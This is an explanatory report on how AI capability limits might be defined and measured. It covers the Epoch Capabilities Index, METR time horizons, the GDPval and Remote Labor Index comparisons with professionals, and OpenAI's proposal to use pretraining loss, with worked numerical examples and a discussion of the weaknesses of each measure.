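On an invented benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 2 and a slope (a) of 2, GPT-5 should score about 79%. Ho and colleagues estimated its ability (C) at 2.65, so a(C − D) is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, and the predicted score is 1/(1 + e^−1.3). GPT-4o, with an ability of 1.77, should score 39%, and Claude 2, at 1.40, should score 23%.

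### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Researchers estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from the scores. They can do this even for models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Here is an invented case with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested |
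| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | Not tested | 73% |

We set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0. The old model scored 50% on it, so its ability is also 0. A score of 88% corresponds to an ability 2 units above the difficulty, so the middle model is at 2. The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The new model scored 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above the difficulty, at 4. We can predict that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 5% on the hard one. We can compare the old and new models only because the middle model took both benchmarks.

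Real results never fit this neatly, and the slopes are unknown too. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of models and benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index that uses a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one.

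### The anchors and the units

Test scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. If we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, the predicted scores stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the two and on the slopes. The predicted scores also stay the same if we double every ability and difficulty and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

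For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models had abilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points.

Only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. A gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a score of 160 is not twice as good as 80. On any one benchmark, each 10-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. For the invented benchmark with a slope of 2, that factor is about 2.3, so a gain of 10 index points would raise a model's score on it from 50% to 70%, and another 10 would raise it to 84%.

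Both anchors are AI models, so a cap at 150 would mean "no more capable than GPT-5". A regulator might be able to enforce that, but the number has no built-in connection to what people can do.

### Values and trend in 2026

Epoch AI publishes most scores with a 90% interval, a range that probably contains the true value. The two anchors have no interval because their values are fixed.

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
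|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Anchor |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend. At 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's 137, the record would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was roughly half a year ahead. The change of method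 makes this comparison approximate.

The intervals are wide for a legal limit. Claude Fable 5 would probably exceed a cap of 160, but its interval includes values below the cap. The interval is more than 6 points wide, which is over five months of progress at the usual rate.

A regulator might instead want to know when progress suddenly speeds up. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But their method also gave false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

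### Evidence that results rise and fall together

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI tested this on 17 benchmarks by comparing how each pair ranked the same models. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks on different subjects (0.68) as for those on the same subject (0.79).

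Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark counted positively towards it, so it looks like general ability.

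The second component was only borderline statistically significant. A high score meant that a model was good at operating a computer and carrying out long tasks, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores, and GPT-5 had the lowest, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It appears to reflect Anthropic's focus on programming, computer use and long tasks.

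Half the variation is a large share for one component, but much remains unexplained. The share may also be an overestimate, because many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models, which can make results look more orderly than they are. When Ho and colleagues checked their formula against actual scores, it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The formula predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and too high a score for several Claude models on one that uses pictures.

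Other researchers have found several underlying skills rather than one. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* cites Burnell and others (2023) and Ruan and others (2024), who identified skills such as reasoning, language modelling and following instructions.

### Why the general component matters for a cap

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. The benchmark results would look much the same in either world.

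A cap on the index would limit every ability in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer could stop paying for improvements in some abilities and use the room under the cap to push others much higher. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. It also notes that training on one kind of task might still improve performance on others.

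Developers can already produce models with different strengths at similar overall levels. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as its general index. A model with a mathematics index of 170 does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general index of 170. The table gives scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

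| Model | General index | Software index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra's mathematics index was a record 170. A cap of 165 on the general index would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, even though Fable 5.1 was better at software engineering. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may have a low general index despite being very capable in its own field. A system built only for breaking into computers could therefore stay far below the cap.

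### Weaknesses that all AI models share

The formula also cannot represent a weakness that all AI models share. Prunty and colleagues found that six AI systems were all poor at tracking objects that are out of sight. If every model does badly on a benchmark for this ability, the fit gives the benchmark a high difficulty and leaves the models' estimated abilities unchanged.

The index therefore describes how AI models differ from one another, and abilities that go together in people need not go together in AI. This matters a great deal when someone tries to add people to the index, but not much when it compares only AI models, because the same tasks are mostly hard for all of them.

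Designers of human tests call a related problem differential item functioning. It occurs when people of the same overall ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group. Suppose an arithmetic question is about cricket scores. Pupils in India may do better on it than equally good pupils in Brazil, because they know what an "over" is. To check for the problem, testers compare pupils with the same overall score, since a group with a lower average on the question might just be weaker at arithmetic.

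If only a few questions are harder for one group than for the other, testers can remove them or give them a separate difficulty for each group, and use the remaining questions to link the two groups. But if most questions are like this, testers have no reliable link and can't put both groups on one scale without further assumptions.

### One person in two places on the scale

On a scale built from AI results, a person's estimated ability can depend heavily on which benchmark is used. In an invented example, a science exam has a difficulty of 1 for AI models and a set of visual puzzles has a difficulty of 3, both with a slope of 1. A person with no scientific training scores 27% on the exam and 98% on the puzzles. Her estimated ability is 0 based on the exam alone and about 6.9 based on the puzzles alone.

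The single ability that best fits her scores, by least squares, is about 4.8. An AI model with that ability should score 98% on the science exam, where she scored 27%. A cap at her level would therefore allow an AI far better at science than she is, and we couldn't tell this from the fitted number.

More precise testing would not solve this. Her scores show that the exam is harder for her, relative to the puzzles, than it is for AI models, but not whether the exam is unusually hard for people or the puzzles unusually easy. Someone has to decide which test is equally hard for people and AI models, and that decision puts the human line at 0, 6.9 or somewhere in between.

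### An attempt to place people on the index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried this with real data by adding groups of people to the results collected by Ho and colleagues and treating each group as another AI model. When it used all the benchmarks, average people ranked above both experts and well-educated people from outside the field.

Part of the reason was missing data. Average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were hard for AI and therefore counted for a lot, while well-educated people had mostly answered difficult science questions. The lab tried filling some gaps by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most expert groups then moved above the average people, but the average people were still too high. The lab thinks more data would probably solve the problem. More data would help put the human groups in the right order,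 but it could not settle which benchmarks are equally hard for people and AI.

For its main results, the lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy and AI found hard, including ARC-AGI and WinoGrande. In effect, this made technical and scientific tests the basis for the common scale. The abilities below are in the lab's units, but with a new zero point because WinoGrande was no longer available.

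| Group | Estimated ability | When the best AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | Not by GPT-5, which was at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

The expert level matched that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a published index of about 145. On this evidence, a cap at the level of a working expert would be near 145, and Claude Fable 5.2 would be 29 points above it. The lab stresses that the benchmarks are simplified and that matching experts on them does not mean a model can replace experts at work.

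The human lines are based on few measurements, mostly two to four per group. The top performer combines a leading player's score on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from pictures, with a three-time gold medallist's score on competition mathematics, so it need not represent any one person. One of the skilled generalist's scores came from a single computer science student. The finance figure for the committee of experts was the rate at which experts agreed with one another rather than a test score.

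Even a well-studied benchmark leaves the position of the human line quite uncertain. The lab lists two expert results on GPQA Diamond, 81% and 70%. If the benchmark had a slope of 2 on the scale Ho and colleagues used, that gap would move the human line by about 0.3 units, which is roughly 7 index points, or half a year of AI progress.

The top line is a poor guide to mathematics in particular. The lab did not expect AI to reach it until 2027, but by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved problems that no living mathematician had been able to solve.

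### Changing the set of benchmarks

The human lines depend heavily on which benchmarks are included, but the pace of AI progress is less sensitive to that choice. Ho and colleagues recalculated the annual improvement of the best models 100 times, each time with some benchmarks randomly removed. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 they got with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit also made little difference.

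This is reassuring for anyone describing a trend, but small differences in pace add up. After two years, the slowest of those rates gives a gain of 0.86 units and the fastest 1.28. Fixing the scores of two AI models, as the published index does, would remove some of that disagreement, but it can't guarantee agreement about models that score far above those two.

Grouping the same questions differently can also change a model's score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 according to a mathematics benchmark and 1 according to a writing benchmark, for an average of 2. If the testers split the mathematics benchmark into algebra and geometry and the model does equally well on both, the average becomes (3 + 3 + 1)/3, or about 2.3. The actual fit is more complicated than an average, but it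 has the same weakness. Fitting the formula to individual questions would avoid this, but for many benchmarks researchers can only get the total scores.

Developers might also train their models for particular tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which major developers had published results with benchmarks on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published results, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Developers wanted high scores at the time, whereas a cap would give them a reason to want low ones, so a regulator would need to run the tests independently.

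### When the number moves but the model does not

Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new benchmark or model can change older models' index scores even if nobody has retested them. Two of Epoch AI's tables show how much this could matter. The one in the middle column includes models up to December 2025, and the one on the right includes models up to August 2026.

| Model | Index in the earlier table | Index in the later table |
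|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |

A cap of 153.2 would have blocked Gemini 3 Pro and allowed GPT-5.2 under the earlier table's scores, and done the opposite under the later table's. The changes are small compared with the intervals, and Epoch AI never intended the scores for this use. But a company could reasonably object to losing permission to sell a model because of new results for its competitors. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model an index of 152, compared with 150 in the later table.

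A regulator could prevent such changes by freezing the benchmarks, their difficulties and slopes, and scoring each new model against them. The limit would then keep its meaning, but the benchmarks would eventually become too easy to tell new models apart, which is the problem the index was meant to solve.

At the top of the scale, technical choices can affect a model's rating more than its ability does. The formula never gives a score of exactly 100%, so a perfect result would require infinite ability. Testers can "clip" a perfect result by replacing it with a slightly lower score. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes this problem in the updated index.

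Suppose a model's only result is a perfect score on the invented benchmark with a slope of 2. Replacing 100% with 99% puts its ability 2.3 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% puts it 3.5 units above. The difference is about 27 index points, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Results on other benchmarks would reduce this effect only if the model had not yet mastered some of them. A regulator using the index as a limit would therefore have to keep adding harder benchmarks, and each addition could change which models were over the limit.

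## Measuring AI against professionals: task length and paid work

A regulator can't tell from a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index what a system could do in an office, but other tests compare AI with working professionals. METR, which pays programmers to attempt long tasks, states a model's ability as a length of human working time. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, each compare AI's work with the finished work of paid professionals. A cap based on such tests could be stated plainly, such as "no more than a day's work" or "no better than a professional".

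### How METR times a task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

The study used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, picking out a certain kind of file from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Finding a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes eight hours.

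METR timed the tasks by hiring professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asking them to work as fast as they could. The professionals made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

Professionals succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. METR ignored the failures when estimating task length because many had causes that don't apply to AI. If half the professionals fail at a task and the other half finish it in two hours, it counts as a two-hour task. AI is therefore compared with the professionals who succeed at a task, and they may be better than the typical professional who attempts it.

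### From success rates to a time horizon

METR runs each model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(horizon / task length)))

The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 on these tasks, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would have a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. For an 80% chance, the task would have to be about five times shorter than the horizon, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

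The same formula gives this model a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few faulty tasks could change them greatly and measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

Toby Ord proposed a different curve, which matches the previous one only at 50%, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a long task is a chain of steps, and the model is equally likely to fail at any of them, its chance of success halves with every two hours added to the task. The model would have only a 6% chance on the eight-hour task, but its 99% horizon would be almost two minutes.

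A model with a 50% success rate can also be much more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at about another third. A model exactly at a legal limit would therefore be fully reliable on some tasks of that length.

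### The tasks run out

| Model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

METR changed its tasks during this period, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The later figures are also much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

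The interval is so wide because the model failed very few of the tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or longer. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The choice of curve adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) calculated in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would take Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.8, below an eight-hour limit.

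METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the set includes much longer tasks and that horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers 13 months of progress. The lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

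The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI directly from the results of 26 systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters more for interpreting the past trend than for setting a cap of several hours, because difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

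### What a cap of one working day would mean

If a law forbade any AI with a horizon above eight hours, Mythos Preview's legality would depend on which success rate the law used. Its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, which would make it illegal, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which would make it legal. Someone worried about misuse might want a success rate below 50%, because an attacker can keep trying. METR's formula would give Mythos a 10% chance of success on tasks of roughly 200 hours, though that is far longer than any task in the set.

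The law would also have to specify whose working day counts. METR's professionals are new to each task, like freelancers or recent hires. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real jobs from METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI's success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the limit is eight hours of an experienced employee's work, it would be 40 to 144 hours in contractor time. GPT-6 Astra, which can handle tasks of about a working week, might then still be legal.

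The choice of work matters even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
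| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

METR considers the individual results noisy, partly because many benchmarks had no timed human attempts. Part of the computer-use gap may have come from poor tools, since three quarters of the failures in one of the tests were inaccurate mouse clicks. But even a much smaller gap would be a problem for a cap. If the gap stays the same and the law stops a system when its software horizon reaches eight hours, its computer-use horizon will be only 5 to 12 minutes. If the law stops it only when both horizons reach eight hours, its software horizon will be between 320 and 800 hours, or about two to five months of full-time work.

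Clip length hardly affected how often models answered questions about videos correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 82% right on clips under two minutes and 67% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolation puts the length at which it would fail half the time at more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of how difficult a question it could handle. Epoch AI adds that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. A cap based on how long tasks take people would forbid a harmless archive search if it treated every long task as hard.

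### GDPval: work in 44 occupations

A regulator could avoid the problem of length by judging the finished work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, does this for 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy, favouring those that pay the most in total wages and that people do mostly on a computer. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and some pictures into a report on an insurance claim.

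People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied finished examples. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. OpenAI used 220 of them for the main comparison. Other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with the AI's, without labels, and judged one better or the two equally good. Each comparison took over an hour.

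The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many long dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes named itself. The Decoder suggested that neat layout may also have won points when the content was no better. Pairs of human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing entries to another set of experts, who rated the AI's work as better 23% of the time.

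Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original comparison, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. An average over all 44 occupations hides differences between occupations and sectors. Some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models came close to the professionals. The best models nearly matched the professionals in the government, retail and wholesale trade sectors.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good workers who tied 14% of the time would each win or tie 57% of comparisons, so GPT-5.2 Pro was well past parity on these tasks.

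### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects, most from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took under 11.5 hours. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. For each project, three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

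When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best AI agent's work passed evaluation on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators recorded faults such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported pass rates of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

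GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of comparisons on GDPval but passed on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. A law against AI that matches professionals at most paid work would have banned GPT-5.2 if it used GDPval as its test, but the model would have been far below the limit if the law used the Remote Labor Index.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which AI does well. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, audio and 3D modelling, partly because evaluators needed to inspect the results in a web browser. AI's weakness with pictures therefore affects its results there much more.

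A whole project also gives a system more chances to fail. An architecture client who orders a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of the bathroom may reject all of them if one is unusable. If a project has five essential parts and a system gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it will complete only about 17% of projects. The client is in effect applying a lowest-score rule to each project, so the automation rate can stay low even when most of the parts are good.

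Brand and Burnham suggested that the longer projects were another reason for the low scores. The Center for AI Safety later found that success did not fall as human working time rose, which counts against this explanation. AI still could not transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, but it finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. The Center concluded that it could not calculate a time horizon for this work.

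The test conditions changed too. The first systems had one hour per project and little suitable software, while the latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise their drafts. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from these changes rather than from better models. Brand and Burnham report that the time limit and software had already improved when Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, so better conditions are unlikely to account for the whole rise.

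A regulator would need people to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with the human evaluators on older AI models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people passed it on 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the actual 3D model to notice that it was crude.

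Neither test covers a whole job. Both give the AI complete instructions in advance and leave out work with colleagues or clients. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GPT-5's instructions to 42% of their original length, it did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

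### Requiring every occupation

A definition that covers every occupation is far harder to meet than one that covers most of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 about an AI that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
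- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel included AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). The median member of each group saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

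The same panel expected AI to reach other professional standards decades earlier. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, and the median superforecaster said 2028. A cap set at eight-hour software tasks could therefore take effect about 20 years before a cap set at the every-occupation standard, though people might call both "human level".

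These dates may be too late. The panel also predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be three to four hours, and Mythos Preview reached that range before the survey closed. But even if the panel is wrong by many years about the every-occupation standard, AI won't meet that standard until it succeeds in the occupation that suits it least. If an AI had a 95% chance of succeeding in each of GDPval's 44 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 10% chance of succeeding in all of them. AI's abilities are correlated, so the true figure would be higher.

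The definition's cost condition is sensible for forecasting because it excludes systems that nobody could afford to use, but it would create a loophole in a legal limit. If an AI outperformed every professional in the world but cost six times as much, the law would not apply to it until the price fell. A government or a criminal group might be willing to pay that much for work that no professional could do.

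### Speed, cost and number of copies

A cap that limits an AI system to the quality of one professional's work does not limit its speed or cost. The GDPval tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues used to compare costs took people an average of 404 minutes and cost $361 in wages. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents per task, making it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper.

Suppose an AI works at GPT-5's speed and price but otherwise equals a professional. A thousand copies would do the work of 90,000 professionals. In an eight-hour day they would complete about 107,000 tasks for roughly $81,000, while the same work by people would cost almost $39 million. The number of copies, their speed and their price would not affect the AI's win rate or time horizon.

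The most capable systems may cost more than this. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project on the Remote Labor Index, about a quarter of the average human price. METR says only that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even so, an operator who can afford many copies can get a large workforce at once, without hiring or training anyone.

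Checking the work takes away most of the speed. Experts needed an average of 109 minutes to review a GDPval task. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a professional would take to try GPT-5 once, review the result and redo the work if it was worse than a human's:

AI's time + review time + (share of failures × human time) = 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without AI. Even if the AI never failed, the professional would be 3.6 times faster. An operator who skips the review gets the full 90-fold speedup, so competition would favour those who supervise least.

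These figures weaken the argument that people could supervise an AI capped at human level. People may be able to check any single piece of the AI's work, but one copy working at GPT-5's speed would keep 24 reviewers busy, and a thousand copies would need 24,000.

METR's way of counting leaves a similar gap. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. This makes sense for measuring difficulty, but it means that a cap on the time horizon would not limit how many short tasks an AI could do. Researching a thousand fraud victims and writing each of them a convincing letter, for example, would count as a thousand short tasks.

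Running several copies of an AI can also make the system more capable than its score suggests. Suppose an AI always succeeds at a third of eight-hour tasks, always fails at a third, and has an even chance on the rest, much like GPT-5 on shorter ones. Its average success rate is 50%, which puts it exactly at a cap of one working day. If ten copies attempt every task and the operator can recognise a correct result, the success rate rises to about 67%. More attempts can't raise it further, because the AI always fails at the remaining tasks. If the copies also divide the work and build on one another's results, as the agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem, they may solve some of those too.

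A regulator could close part of this gap by also limiting how much work an operator's copies do in a day, for example to the output of 100 professionals. The limit would apply to whoever runs the system. To check compliance, inspectors would have to know how many copies were running and where, which they could not learn by testing the model in a laboratory.

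## Prediction loss as a ceiling: OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

To apply any of the limits above, a tester has to give a finished system tasks and mark the results. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, which developers can do earlier and without setting any tasks. Anthropic replied twelve days later with figures of its own and several objections.

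### Loss and perplexity

A language model starts its training by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

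loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Suppose a model sees "I" and gives the next word, "really", a probability of 50%, then gives "like" 25% and "chocolate" 12.5%. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. If the model had given "chocolate" 25%, its loss would have been 1.16. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

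Perplexity is e^loss, which is 4 for the first model and about 3.2 for the second. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes its results as the loss, which is also called "cross-entropy loss" or "log-perplexity".

A lower loss means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum loss. Developers would agree not to build a model that scores below it.

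### Pachocki's case for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist made the proposal on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that the intelligence in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text, and that most of the field's varied techniques only harness it. Compressing text and predicting it are the same problem, because a compression program can give shorter codes to tokens with a higher predicted probability, using 1 bit for a token at 50% and 3 bits for one at 12.5%. The rest of the sentence after "I" takes 6 bits with the first model above and 5 with the second. To save more bits, a model has to learn more of the patterns in the text, from spelling to how a computer program works.

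Pachocki also argued that perplexity stays useful longer than other measures, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). He said that models soon master any benchmark made of particular tasks, but OpenAI had used perplexity for years, and drops in it had reliably preceded new abilities. The table gives the losses he published and what he connected with them. The third column converts each loss into a probability, e^(−loss), which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

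| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Models of 2026 | Below 0.8 | At least 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

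Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to problems that had been open for years appeared one after another in a single chat thread. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that Pachocki thought a similar rush of advances in pretraining itself was conceivable as soon as 2027. He doubted that methods for monitoring and aligning AI would keep up.

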